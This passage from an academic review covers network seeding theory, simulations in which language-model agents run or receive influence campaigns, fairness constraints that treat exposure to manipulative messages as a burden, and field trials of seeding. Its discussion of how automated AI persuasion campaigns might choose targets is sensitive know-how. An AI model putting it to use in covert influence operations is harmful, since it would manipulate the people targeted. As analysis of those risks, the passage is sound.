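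A very small amount of outside influence removed most of this advantage. The reference level for α was the value at which the whole network adopted within 100 steps in half of the trials. The advantage had already dropped sharply at 0.26% of that level, the lowest setting above zero, and was almost gone above 3%. If advertising acted alone on 1,000 people, the reference level would be about a 7% chance of adoption per person per step, and 0.26% of it would produce only one new adopter every five or six steps. Each of these adopters acts as an extra seed in a random place, which is probably why so few are needed.

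Rossman and Fisher measured how quickly people adopt. Everyone in their model eventually does if α is above zero, so the choice of seed can't change the final reach. Most of their results are for a single seed. With several targeted seeds, the advantage over the same number of random ones was about a tenth as large, but outside influence reduced it less. A campaign that contacts fifty carefully chosen people might therefore keep a small lead over one that contacts fifty at random, even with some advertising.

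### What cheap AI conversation might do

None of this work includes the cost of an AI conversation, so applying it to AI campaigns is an inference. An AI agent can write to a stranger without going through the stranger's friends, so its messages would count as outside influence. If agents could reach most of a population and persuade even a few people, α could rise above the level at which a central seed loses its advantage. The campaign would then have little reason to search for hubs.

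This argument has several weak points. In the formula, α counts people who adopt, so a message that nobody believes does not raise it. The simulated steps have no fixed length in days, so measured effects of AI persuasion cannot be inserted directly. More importantly, α is the same for everyone, whereas an AI campaign could concentrate on the people who respond best, which would leave them more exposed than others. For topics already in the news, α was probably above zero long before AI, so cheap conversation would make the most difference to claims that people could otherwise hear only from one another, such as a new rumour.

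Contacting someone also doesn't necessarily make them a seed in the theory's sense, because many people will ignore the message. If one stranger in fifty passes it on, a campaign needs about 500 contacts to get ten working seeds. That would be impractical with human staff and easy with automation, but it means that 490 more people, who are not counted in the theory, receive an unwanted message.

In the thirteen-person network used earlier, the two greedy seeds, A and B, reach 6.0 people on average. Four random seeds reach 5.6 and five reach 6.7, so a sender who ignores the network needs three extra contacts to reach at least as many people.

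| Person | Chance of exposure, seeds A and B | Chance of exposure, five random seeds | Average copies received if the campaign contacts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| A2 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Each of 4 shared followers | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2 |
| A's other follower | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Each of B's 3 followers | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| C and D, each | 0 | 0.51 | 1.5 |

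With random seeds, C and D go from no exposure to about an even chance of it, while A and B are no longer certain to be contacted. If the campaign contacts everyone and people still pass the message on, the hubs receive the fewest copies, because they have many followers but follow nobody. The shared followers, who follow two hubs, receive the most. When everyone in a one-way network is contacted, repeated exposure therefore depends on how many accounts a person follows.

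### Where selection still matters

Random seeds do badly when people need to hear a message from more than one contact before they accept it. In a population of 1,000 where everyone has about ten random ties, two random seeds have only about a 10% chance of sharing a contact whom they could persuade together. In a population of 100,000, the chance is about 0.1%. Akbarpour and colleagues accept that their result can fail in these cases, although it may survive if enough people need only one contact. Choosing whom to contact also matters for stopping a message. In a star-shaped network, persuading the central person not to pass on a rumour ends its spread, while persuading a few random people has almost no effect. People who try to correct false claims may therefore have a stronger reason to contact hubs than people who spread those claims.

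Attention is another limit, because an automated campaign can multiply its messages but not the time people have to read them. Vohra (2025), in *Strategic Influencers and the Shaping of Beliefs*, models people who divide their attention between friends, campaigns and outside sources that reinforce what they already think. With one campaign, the average long-run belief is:

B = (1/N) Σ qᵢ[(1 − bᵢ)f(aᵢ) + bᵢ]

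The model has N people. Person i starts with a belief bᵢ, from 0 (opposed to the campaign) to 1 (in full agreement). The campaign spends aᵢ on that person and wins a share f(aᵢ) of the attention they give to outside sources. A person's centrality, qᵢ, is higher if they influence more people and if they pay more attention to outside sources. The campaign should spend most where qᵢ(1 − bᵢ) is highest. A central supporter with qᵢ = 5 and bᵢ = 0.9 scores 0.5, while a peripheral opponent with qᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0.1 scores 0.9. The campaign would spend more on the opponent because the supporter already hears similar messages elsewhere.

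A rival campaign can reverse this preference. Vohra gives an example with two equally central people, one supporting each side, in which both campaigns spend more on the person who disagrees with them. But if spending on a person takes more attention from the rival than it gains for the spender, each campaign favours its own supporters, who would then receive most of its messages even though they need the least persuading. This can happen when people tire of repeated messages and turn back to their usual sources. When people have no initial leaning, both campaigns favour central people under a broad range of assumptions, so competition alone does not shift exposure away from them.

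Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, found even stronger concentration in a model where campaigns exert constant pressure on people who average the opinions around them. In 100 random networks of 100 people each, the optimized plan put most of its budget on the most central tenth. This worked better than dividing the budget in proportion to centrality (a score of 0.50 compared with 0.42). In another example, one person was the only bridge between two tightly connected groups. The plan put most of the budget on the larger group, the rest on the bridge's contact in the smaller group, and nothing on the bridge. So someone with high betweenness can escape direct exposure even when a campaign is optimizing for network position.

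The benefit of optimizing was greatest when budgets were low but still large enough to have an effect. As every campaign's budget grew, the benefit shrank and then fell sharply. This happened because rivals' spending overwhelmed the optimized plan, although the pattern fits the idea that choosing whom to contact matters less when contact is cheap. The rivals spent at random, so a competent opponent might change the result.

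None of these models includes the risk of discovery. If one recipient in a thousand reports a suspicious message, the chance of at least one report is about 1% when ten people are contacted and about 63% when a thousand are. A covert operation may therefore contact fewer people than it could, which would leave exposure concentrated. Rossman and Fisher likewise mention clandestine communication as a case where central people can keep their advantage. How far the risk of discovery restrains real operations is an empirical question.

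People may also reject messages that are too far from their own views. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, trained a language model to write posts that engage as many simulated users as possible. A user who sees a post engages only if its position is close enough to their own opinion. If they engage, their followers see it too. If positions run from 0 to 1 and the allowed distance is 0.2, a post at 0.7 engages only people between about 0.5 and 0.9. Someone at 0.2 who follows one of them may see the post but will not spread it.

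The language model learned to match its posts to the opinions in the network. If the network had two camps, with opinions at 0.2 and 0.8, no single post could engage both, and a model rewarded for engagement would presumably write for whichever camp would spread its posts further from the model's position. Most of the people exposed would then be in that camp, even if no one had explicitly targeted it. Rewarding engagement also doesn't train the model to change anyone's mind, because it gets engagement by agreeing with people. A campaign meant to persuade would need a different objective, and perhaps a different message for each camp.

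Contacting everyone at once can backfire when people need their friends to take part too. Iyer and Adamic modelled products that people use to communicate with friends. Suppose everyone receives an offer, 10% accept, and a person is satisfied only if at least three friends also use the product. Someone with ten friends then has only a 7% chance of being satisfied at the start. In the model, dissatisfied people leave for good. Introducing the product in one community, or offering it to people only once some of their friends regularly use it, often produced more lasting use. A campaign for collective action might face the same problem and concentrate on one community even if it could contact everyone.

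### Simulations with language-model agents

Most of the models above reduce a message to a probability or a number. In newer simulations, language models play the members of a population, reading messages and writing replies. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed AI persuaders in small networks of these simulated people, while *IO Factory* and *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* simulated whole campaigns. These simulations can show how a campaign might unfold under stated assumptions, but none of the three has been validated against human exposure. None compared central seeds with random ones either, so they do not test whether hubs matter less when contact is cheap.

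| Simulation | Size | Network | Baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IO Factory* | 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign accounts, in 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two designs | Simulated follower network | Same population without the campaign | Average opinion moved 0.13 to 0.34 points further towards the campaign's goal on a 10-point scale |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | 18 to 42 agents, 4,400 runs | Five networks taken from Twitter | Each language model's own answer outside any network | With two rival persuaders, direct exposure predicted opinion change more strongly than relayed exposure in most cases |
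| *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* | 30 agents, 992 runs | Usually four randomly chosen accounts followed per agent | Same population without a campaign | Success depended on whether the rivals spent their budgets at the same time |

*IO Factory* also includes a run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 campaign accounts, but this shows only that the software works at that size. The evidence about influence comes from the smaller runs, which had one campaign account for every ten civilians. Only about half of the civilians in those runs had a recorded interaction with a campaign account. Cheap accounts did not reach every civilian, because their posts still had to appear in people's feeds.

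The figures on relaying are harder to interpret. *IO Factory* reports a "civilian-mediated reach" of about 9,300, which would be more than nine tenths of the population if it counts people. But by another of its measures, civilians relayed very little, so the first figure may include more than forwarded campaign posts. Although the reported reach is an average for the whole population, the simulator records each exposure and who follows whom, so it should be possible to break exposure down by degree.

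*IO Factory* assumes the effect of repetition rather than measuring it. A separate language model judges how persuasive each post is, and a formula multiplies that score by the reader's trust in the source and several other factors, including a weight that falls each time the reader sees the same post again. If repeated contact wore down real people's resistance, or annoyed them into rejecting the message, the simulation would not show it unless researchers changed the formula.

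*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* separates direct from relayed exposure more clearly. When two persuaders argued for opposite sides, each direct exposure was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents saw about 50 direct messages from each side over ten rounds, so the shifts added up to 0.16 to 0.32. Messages relayed by other agents usually had much weaker associations, though with one language model the association for one side's relayed messages was about as strong as for direct ones.

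With a single persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with the next change in opinion. Agents generally moved towards the persuader's position, but there was no run without a persuader to show how much they would have moved anyway. The persuader always occupied the most-followed position, and an agent's starting opinion depended on its place in the network, so the effect of position is hard to separate from that of prior belief. More ties did not always mean more influence, since the densest network had the smallest share of agents moving towards the persuader.

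In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, each side could make 250 message deliveries to random recipients, or about eight per agent. The side arguing for a contested claim gained most when it delivered its messages early and its opponent delivered late, and gained little when both delivered at the same time. Under every pair of schedules, at least one side had a reason to change its own. When simple numerical agents replaced the language models, with the same network and deliveries, delivering late was best for both sides. The best timing, and therefore the prediction of when people will receive the messages, may depend heavily on how a simulation represents its audience.

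The no-campaign runs are a necessary baseline because opinions drifted even without a campaign, by up to 0.15 in either direction on a scale from −1 to 1. On the false claim that a childhood vaccine causes autism, drift accounted for about two fifths of the apparent effect of the two campaigns. Language-model populations may also agree too readily. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* cites a benchmark of human discussions on more than 100 topics, in which groups of role-playing models converged more than people did.

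The design also makes exposure more equal than it would be on most platforms. Recipients are chosen at random, and in the standard network every agent follows four others and reads all their posts, though some agents have larger audiences than others. The simulation can show how opinions change when everyone receives a similar number of messages, but not who would receive more if a campaign chose its own targets.

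## Theory: fairness constraints when exposure is a burden

Computer scientists began adding fairness constraints to influence maximization because they worried that small or isolated groups would miss useful messages, such as health advice. When the message is manipulative, the groups that miss it are better off, so a constraint meant to protect them can harm them by exposing them to it.

### Why maximizing reach leaves groups out

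A seed in a densely connected group usually informs more people than a seed elsewhere, so an algorithm that maximizes only the total number reached tends to choose seeds from the dense group. Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization*, simulated a core of 50 people and a periphery of 150. Any two core members had a tie with probability 0.5, all other pairs had one with probability 0.1, and each tie carried the message 5% of the time. A standard algorithm chose most of its five seeds from the core. The average core member then had a more than 25% chance of receiving the message, compared with about 5% in the periphery. The core made up a quarter of the population but about three fifths of the people reached.

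Small groups have a further disadvantage, because a group of ten people can never add more than ten to the total. Tsang, Wilder and colleagues introduced fairness between groups to this problem in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019). They used four networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people from earlier work on HIV prevention. With 15 seeds, the greedy algorithm reached almost nobody in one sexual-orientation minority. In simulated networks of 500 people, modelled on part of California, it failed to reach one group, defined by region and ethnicity, in every run.

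### Four definitions of fairness

Let x_g(S) be the expected share of group g that receives the message when the campaign starts from the set of seeds S.

#### Seed quotas

A seed quota gives each group the same rate of being chosen, which is called access parity:

|S ∩ V_g| / |V_g| = k/n for every group g

Here V_g is the set of people in group g, k is the number of seeds and n is the size of the population. If a town has groups of 700 and 300 people, a campaign with 20 seeds takes 14 from the larger group and 6 from the smaller. Optimizing within the quotas is easy. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (Du, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which the campaign takes the people with the most ties in each group. Quotas equalize direct exposure but do not control relayed exposure.

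#### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires the message to reach the same share of every group:

maximize σ(S), subject to x_g(S) = x_h(S) for every pair of groups g and h

As before, σ(S) is the expected spread. This is a form of exposure parity (equal average exposure across groups, including relayed messages), except that it ignores repeated copies.

Exact parity is often impossible with a fixed set of seeds. Suppose Ann passes messages to Ben three times in four, Ben never passes anything to Ann, and each is a group of one. Seeding Ann gives her a 100% chance of exposure and Ben a 75% chance, while seeding Ben gives Ann no chance and Ben a 100% chance. The only fair fixed choice is to seed nobody. A lottery that seeds Ann four times in five and Ben otherwise gives each an 80% chance.

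*On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi, 2023) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm that picks a fixed set of seeds can guarantee any constant fraction of the best fair result, even if it is allowed to violate parity to a limited degree. The paper's practical methods therefore choose a seed set at random. They first find seed sets that work well for each group or for the whole population, then use linear programming to give each set a probability so that the expected share of people reached matches across groups.

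#### Maximin fairness

Maximin fairness tries to do as well as possible for the group that the campaign reaches least:

maximize min_g x_g(S)

Maximin does not require equality. It prefers a plan that reaches 50% of one group and all of another to a plan that reaches 49.9% of both. Becker and colleagues used this example to argue for parity instead.

The greedy guarantee fails here because seeds no longer have diminishing returns. Suppose there are two groups of two people, with no ties between any of them, and one person in each group is already a seed. A third seed leaves the worst-off group at 50%, but a fourth can bring both groups to 100%. Tsang and colleagues instead set a target share, tested whether some set of seeds could bring every group up to it, and adjusted the target to find the highest feasible one. To test a target, their algorithm gives people fractional probabilities of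 being seeds, shifts weight towards those who help the groups still below the target, and then rounds the probabilities to a definite set.

*Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster method. For each group, it ranks the seeds that best reach that group, including seeds from other groups. It then merges the lists by repeatedly taking the candidate who does most for the worst-off group. This usually works better than taking seeds evenly from all the lists, but only the even version has a guarantee that holds for every network. That guarantee is weak, at about 16% of the best possible result for the worst-off group when there are four groups.

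#### Mutual fairness

Expected shares can hide very unequal outcomes. Suppose a message reaches either everyone in a group or nobody, with equal probability. Two such groups satisfy demographic parity, since each has an expected share of 50%. But if their outcomes are independent, then half the time one group receives everything and the other nothing. Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport*, proposed a measure that compares the groups within each run:

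F = E[1 − |X_A − X_B|]

X_A and X_B are the shares of groups A and B reached in a single run. F is 1 if the two groups always have the same outcome and 0.5 if their outcomes are independent. The difference also appeared in a network of 90 people from an Indian village. As the probability of passing the message along each tie rose from 0 to 0.5, the groups' expected shares became somewhat more equal while mutual fairness fell sharply.

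To improve F, their algorithm repeatedly draws a new set of seeds from people whom the current seeds tend to reach, avoiding those whose audiences overlap. It usually keeps the better set but sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck. A campaign that reaches nobody scores a perfect 1, so the algorithm also gives some weight to total reach.

### What fairness costs in reach

The price of fairness is the largest possible reach divided by the largest reach that satisfies the constraint. In theory, it has no upper limit. For example, a network could consist of a star, with 100 people around its centre, and a separate pair of people, where each tie has a 50% chance of carrying the message. One member of the pair forms a group alone, and everybody else forms the other. With one seed, starting at the centre of the star reaches 51 people on average, but never the one-person group.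 Any seed that can reach that person reaches only 1.5 people on average, so the price is 34.

Measured prices are much lower. The table converts them into the share of reach that a campaign keeps, compared with greedy selection.

| Constraint | Network and groups | Reach kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin (Tsang and colleagues) | Homeless young people, by four demographic traits | About 87–95% |
| Maximin (Tsang and colleagues) | Simulated Californian networks, by region | Less than 72% |
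| Exact demographic parity (Becker and colleagues) | Simulated Californian networks, by gender and region | 55–60% |
| Demographic parity with gaps of 7 to 8 percentage points (Becker and colleagues) | Same | 81–85% |
| Seed quotas (Du and colleagues) | Simulated dense and sparse groups | 78% |
| Seed quotas (Du and colleagues) | BlogCatalog, a blogging site, by community | Nearly 100% |
| Mutual fairness (Chowdhary and colleagues) | One simulated Californian network, by gender | 80% |
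| Mutual fairness (Chowdhary and colleagues) | High school, by gender | 98% |

Budgets, groups and transmission probabilities differ between rows, so the rows cannot be used to rank the four definitions. The seed-quota figures also count repeated benefits to the same person. All the results come from simulated spread, even those on real networks.

Requiring exact equality between groups substantially reduces the number of people reached, while allowing a small gap recovers much of that loss. In the extreme case, where every person is treated as a separate group, the exact-parity methods of Becker and colleagues reached nobody in random networks of 200 people.

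The benefit of fair selection also depends on how many ties cross between groups. Chowdhary and colleagues found little benefit when about 5% did, because the greedy algorithm already had to put seeds in both groups, or when 40% to 50% did, because the message spread between them anyway. Fair selection helped most between these extremes. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (Abhelakh, Mao and Wang, 2026) extends such methods to networks where people interact in groups rather than pairs. In seven real networks of this kind, its method achieved about the same reach as leading methods with much less disparity.

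### Why equal seeding produces unequal exposure

Du and colleagues worked out how far access parity can be from exposure parity. In their model, each person's outcome is:

Y = α + βT + γ × (number of the person's contacts who are seeds)

T is 1 for a seed and 0 for anyone else, and α is a common baseline that cancels out in comparisons between groups. The message travels only one step. If the outcome counts messages, β is the number of copies a seed gets from the campaign and γ is the average number that each seeded contact passes on.

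Suppose that groups A and B have n_A and n_B members, of whom the campaign seeds shares π_A and π_B. Two members of A have a tie with probability p_A, two members of B with probability p_B, and a member of each with probability q. The campaign chooses its seeds without looking at the ties. Leaving out the baseline, the expected averages are:

μ_A = βπ_A + γ[(n_A − 1)p_Aπ_A + n_Bqπ_B]

μ_B = βπ_B + γ[(n_B − 1)p_Bπ_B + n_Aqπ_A]

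Subtracting one from the other and regrouping the terms gives the decomposition:

μ_A − μ_B = κ₁(π_A − π_B) + κ₂π_B

κ₁ = β + γ[(n_A − 1)p_A − n_Aq]

κ₂ = γ(d_A − d_B)

Here d_A and d_B are the average numbers of ties the model predicts for members of groups A and B: d_A = (n_A − 1)p_A + n_Bq, and d_B = (n_B − 1)p_B + n_Aq.

The allocation part, κ₁(π_A − π_B), comes from seeding the groups at different rates and disappears under access parity, when the campaign contacts both groups at the same rate. The structural part, κ₂π_B, remains, so the group whose members have more ties on average still receives more relayed messages per person.

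#### The triangle and the pair

Du and colleagues give an example with two groups. Group A has three people who all know one another, and group B has a connected pair and an isolated person. No ties connect the groups, and each seed adds one unit to itself and one to each contact.

With one seed in each group, A's seed benefits all three members, so A's mean is 1. If B's seed is one of the pair, two of B's three members benefit, so B's mean is 2/3. Adding the isolated person as a second seed raises B's mean to 1, but B's seed rate is then 2/3 and A's is 1/3. No choice of seeds on this network, except choosing nobody, equalizes both seed rates and outcomes.

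The decomposition applies here if the campaign picks seeds at random within each group. Members of A have two ties on average and members of B have 2/3, so κ₂ is 4/3. With a seed rate of one third in both groups, the structural part is 4/9. That is the correct gap, because a random seed in B is sometimes the isolated person and so produces an average of 5/9 rather than 2/3.

#### A larger network

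In one of the paper's test networks, A and B have 500 members each, with about 32 ties per person in A and 12 in B. The campaign seeds 10% of the population, β is 1 and γ is 0.3. Equal seed rates give averages of 1.07 in A and 0.47 in B, a gap of 0.60. To close this gap, the campaign would have to seed 5.2% of A and 14.8% of B, which would bring both averages to 0.63.

A planner who looks at individual ties can do better by choosing seeds whose contacts are mostly in the group that is behind. In this network, that reduced the smallest possible gap under access parity from 0.60 to 0.13. The researchers also compared men with women using friendships among 1.6 million people on Pokec, a Slovak social network. Filling equal quotas with the best-connected people left a modelled gap of 0.10. Choosing different people within the same quotas almost eliminated the gap and kept 99% of the total outcome.

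The structural part also depends on how people divide their attention. If exposure depends on the share of a person's contacts who are seeds, rather than the number, equal seed rates give equal expected exposure to everyone with at least one tie. A gap then remains only if one group has more isolated people. The same uncertainty about attention made it hard to say whether hubs receive more relayed messages. Longer cascades add another uncertainty. When the researchers let messages travel further, strict access parity left clearly larger gaps in three of four networks if each tie carried the message 5% of the time, but in none at 1%.

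### When being reached is harmful

Fairness research usually treats selection as an advantage. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness in Graph Mining* that a positive prediction, such as admission to a university, is advantageous in most cases. The studies of influence maximization likewise mention HIV prevention, job advertisements and access to credit. Exposure to manipulative messages is a burden, so the triangle in the example above becomes the disadvantaged group. An audit of direct contacts alone would find nothing wrong, because the campaign treated the groups equally.

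Maximin fairness becomes harmful in this setting because it requires sending more messages to the group that has received the fewest. Demographic parity is ambiguous because a campaign can achieve it by reducing exposure in one group or increasing it in the other. In the larger network, moving from equal seed rates to equal outcomes reduces A's average by 41% and the total by 19%, but increases B's average by a third. In the six-person network, adding the isolated person as a seed also achieves parity, but this seems fairer to no one, since nobody receives fewer messages and one person who would have received none now gets one.

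A cap on the most exposed group is the natural replacement for maximin. It requires x_g(S) ≤ c for every group, or applies the same limit to average copies. Another option is to limit total exposure regardless of group. The table shows what a campaign could do in the six-person network if it sent as many messages as each rule allowed. Each seed receives one copy and passes one to every contact.

| Rule | Seeds | Average copies in A | Average copies in B | Total copies |
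|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed per group | One in the triangle, one in the pair | 1 | 2/3 | 5 |
| Parity, achieved by adding a seed | One in the triangle, one in the pair, the isolated person | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| No group may average more than 2/3 | One in the pair | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| No more than three copies in total | One in the triangle | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| No more than three copies in total | One in the pair, the isolated person | 0 | 1 | 3 |

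The cap of 2/3 prevents the campaign from seeding the triangle, since a single seed there produces an average of 1. More generally, a dense group reaches its cap after fewer seeds, so to continue, a campaign would move to sparser groups. How much this protects people depends on how high the cap is. If it were 1, the campaign could send all six copies in the parity row. And because the cap applies to a group's average, one person could still receive dozens of messages.

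The limit on total exposure guarantees fewer messages overall but doesn't control who gets them, so a campaign could send them all to one group. If each exposure does about the same harm, it is best to limit the total first, then add a cap to keep exposure from concentrating in one group. If harm grows faster with repetition, a limit per person matters more than either. Parity helps detect when one group bears a heavier burden, but it is a poor target because a campaign can meet it by exposing more people.

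The choice of seeds within each group may also matter more than the split between groups. On Pokec, random seeds with the same quotas produced only 12% of the total exposure that the best-connected people did. In that model, preventing a campaign from selecting people by their number of ties would therefore reduce exposure far more than rebalancing between men and women would. But the model stops after one step, and random seeds do much better when messages travel further, as Akbarpour and colleagues showed.

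### Fair limits on harmful messages

A related line of research already treats the message as harmful. *Influence minimization* asks how to reduce the spread of a message that has already started. *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking* (2024) lists three ways to do it: spreading accurate information in competition with the false claim, blocking ties, and blocking people. In the version defined in *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies* (2023), the planner knows the seeds S and may block at most b people or ties:

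choose B, with |B| ≤ b, to minimize the expected spread from S once B is blocked

This option lowers total exposure and has no term for groups. It is also harder to optimize than influence maximization, because the expected spread lacks the property that gives a greedy algorithm its usual guarantee.

Adding fairness to this problem requires deciding what the groups should share equally. Saxena and colleagues describe two versions of equity. The number of people saved from exposure can be proportional to each group's size, or to the number of its members whom the rumour would have reached. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization*, use the second idea. For each group they calculate the share of its expected exposure that the blocking prevents:

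(exposure prevented in group g) / (exposure in group g without blocking)

They then minimize the difference between the highest and lowest shares, while limiting how much total effectiveness the planner may give up. In practice, their greedy algorithm maximizes a weighted sum of a fairness score and the total amount blocked.

These rules can lead to very different burdens. Suppose a rumour would reach 40 people in one group of 100 and 10 in another, and a platform can prevent 20 of these exposures, divided between the groups in any way.

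| Rule | Prevented in each group | Still exposed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Savings proportional to group size | 10 and 10 | 30 and 0 |
| Equal share of exposure prevented | 16 and 4 | 24 and 6 |
| Lowest possible exposure in the worst-hit group | 20 and 0 | 20 and 10 |

Every row leaves 30 people exposed, so a planner who counts only the total would have no preference among the rules. Saving people in proportion to group size protects the second group completely and leaves all the exposure in the first. Equal shares keep the original four-to-one ratio of exposure between the groups. Only the last rule reduces that ratio, but it gives the second group no protection.

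Fang and colleagues defend equal shares because they think intervention should not worsen existing disparities or disadvantage sparsely connected communities. They illustrate this with a small network of karate club members, where the best-connected person starts the harmful message and the planner can immunize three people. Without intervention, the three communities would account for 62%, 26% and 12% of the exposure. Under equal shares, they received 59%, 28% and 13% of the protection, close to those proportions. Maximin gave them 48%, 32% and 20%, so the least exposed community got more of the protection than its share of the exposure. If the aim is to relieve the people who carry the heaviest burden, matching protection to exposure is only a partial answer, because it leaves the relative burdens unchanged.

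These calculations also leave out the burden on the people who are blocked. If a platform restricts an ordinary user because many messages would pass through them, that person loses some of their ability to speak, even if they would never have shared the false claim. Spreading a correction avoids this but adds another message for people to read.

### Who would apply such a constraint

A covert operator has no reason to limit exposure for the sake of fairness, since doing so would usually reduce its reach. It might even use a maximin algorithm if it needed supporters in every community. Fairness constraints therefore protect people from such an operator only if someone else can enforce them.

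A platform is the most plausible candidate, because it holds much of the network data and can remove accounts, reduce the distribution of posts or limit repeated delivery. It would first have to detect the operation. The blocking methods assume the planner knows where the message started, and by the time a platform finds this out, much of the exposure may already have happened. The platform would also need to decide which groups count. Fang and colleagues used regions on Pokec, but had to infer communities from the ties on their other three networks. A cap based on inferred communities could miss a burden on an ethnic or religious minority whose members are spread across several communities.

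Lawful campaigns could adopt constraints voluntarily. A health agency offering HIV tests has good reason to use maximin fairness, and Tsang and colleagues suggest that public and community bodies may have to avoid large disparities between groups. The agency might also limit repeated messages to people who have already responded. For a political party or an advertiser, it is less clear whether contact is a benefit or a burden, and recipients may disagree. For these senders, a cap on messages per person is easier to justify than a requirement to reach every group equally.

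An auditor could apply the same measures to delivery records, even without being able to choose the seeds or block messages. For a single past campaign, mutual fairness is more informative than expected shares, because only one of the possible outcomes happened.

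## Field experiments: seeding through central people

Simulations show where a message would go if people passed it on as a model assumes. To see what people actually do, researchers have run randomized trials in which different villages receive the same message through different seeds. In most of these trials, researchers promoted health products or farming methods and measured success by what people did afterwards. Only in a few did they record who had received the message.

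### The best-connected people and the friends of random people

*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) compared three kinds of seeds among 5,773 participants in 32 villages in rural Honduras. In some villages, the seeds were chosen at random. In others, they were the people whom neighbours named most often as a friend or relative. In the rest, they were friends of random villagers, a method called friendship nomination that uses the friendship paradox and needs no network map. On average, 1.4 times as many villagers named the nominated friends as named the random seeds, and 2.2 times as many named the best-connected seeds.

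The researchers promoted two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, and used each method in nine villages per product. Seeds made up 5% of each village. Every seed received the product, instructions and four tickets to give to people in other households. Those people could exchange the tickets for the same product at a local shop. Anyone who exchanged a ticket received four more to pass on, so one seed could start up to 20 exchanges.

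| Seeds | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Best-connected villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| Friends of random villagers | 74.3% | 54.5% |

Seeding through nominated friends worked best for multivitamins, and seeding through the best-connected villagers did worse than seeding through random ones. For chlorine, the seeding method made no detectable difference. The tests behind the multivitamin result treated every ticket as independent, although tickets in the same village passed through the same few people, so the differences are probably less certain than they look. In a model that allowed for differences between villages, people still redeemed first-round tickets at 1.65 times the rate when the seeds were nominated friends rather than random villagers. There was no clear advantage in the second round.

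The tickets also removed one of the main advantages of having many ties, because someone with forty friends received four tickets like everyone else. Advice could spread without a ticket, but the best-connected seeds spread it no better than random seeds did. In both sets of villages, 27.6% of non-seed ticket recipients scored highly on a test about multivitamins.

Kim and colleagues suggested that popular people tend to be friends with one another, so a campaign that starts with them reaches the same crowd repeatedly and misses people at the edges of the village. The same overlap leads a greedy algorithm to pass over the second-biggest hub. Nominated friends are better connected than average but more scattered than the most popular people.

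*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) compared nominated with random seeds in a larger trial, among 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. It did not test seeding through the best-connected people. Health workers visited the chosen households every month for 22 months to give advice on pregnancy and infant care. The share of households chosen ranged from none to all, in eight steps. Two years after the first survey, the researchers measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among all participants, visited or not.

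The researchers then estimated what share of households the health workers had to visit for a village to do about as well as one where they visited every household. Nomination was discernibly more efficient than random selection for 34 of the 117 outcomes, reducing the share of households that needed visits by an average of 7.4 percentage points. For example, for the belief that fathers should accompany mothers to prenatal care, visiting 32% of households was enough with nomination, compared with 39% with random selection.

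The advantage looks smaller in other analyses. Among households that received at least 15 of the 22 planned visits, nomination was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but the average reduction was 2.9%. The average reduction was about 1.5% for the effect on households that were not chosen, which could benefit only through other people, though it was larger in villages with few seeds. So a campaign using nomination would need fewer contacts, but most of the direct exposure would remain.

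The visits also significantly affected the seeds' immediate contacts for 11 of 44 practices, and people at least two steps away for 10. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, which suggests that a message can travel well beyond the people who act on it.

### People known for spreading news

Another way to find seeds without a network map is to ask villagers who is good at spreading news. *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019) tested this method in two Indian states. The "gossips" are the people villagers named.

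In Karnataka, researchers told three or five households in each of 213 villages about a free raffle for cash and a mobile phone. Anyone could enter by making a free call. The households told were chosen at random in a third of the villages, were those of respected elders in another third, and were those of gossips in the rest. Villages averaged 8.1 calls with random households, 6.9 with elders and 11.7 with gossips.

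The difference between gossips and random seeds could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Some random seeds were also gossips, which blurs the comparison. Villages with at least one gossip among the seeds produced about 3.8 more calls than villages with none, and the evidence for this difference was stronger (p = 0.04). But the number of calls varied widely, and half the villages produced three or fewer. The researchers excluded one village with 106 calls because a randomly chosen seed there, who was also a gossip, had made posters.

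The Haryana trial tested ways to promote childhood vaccination in 521 villages. The researchers asked six people in each village to spread the word about monthly immunization camps. Those who agreed received a text and a call every month for a year. With random seeds, an average of 18.1 children received a vaccine at each camp. With gossips, the average was 4.9 higher, an increase of 27% (p = 0.05). In other villages, the seeds were people whom others trusted, or who were both trusted and good at spreading news. Vaccinations in these villages fell in between, and were not statistically distinguishable from those with either gossips or random seeds.

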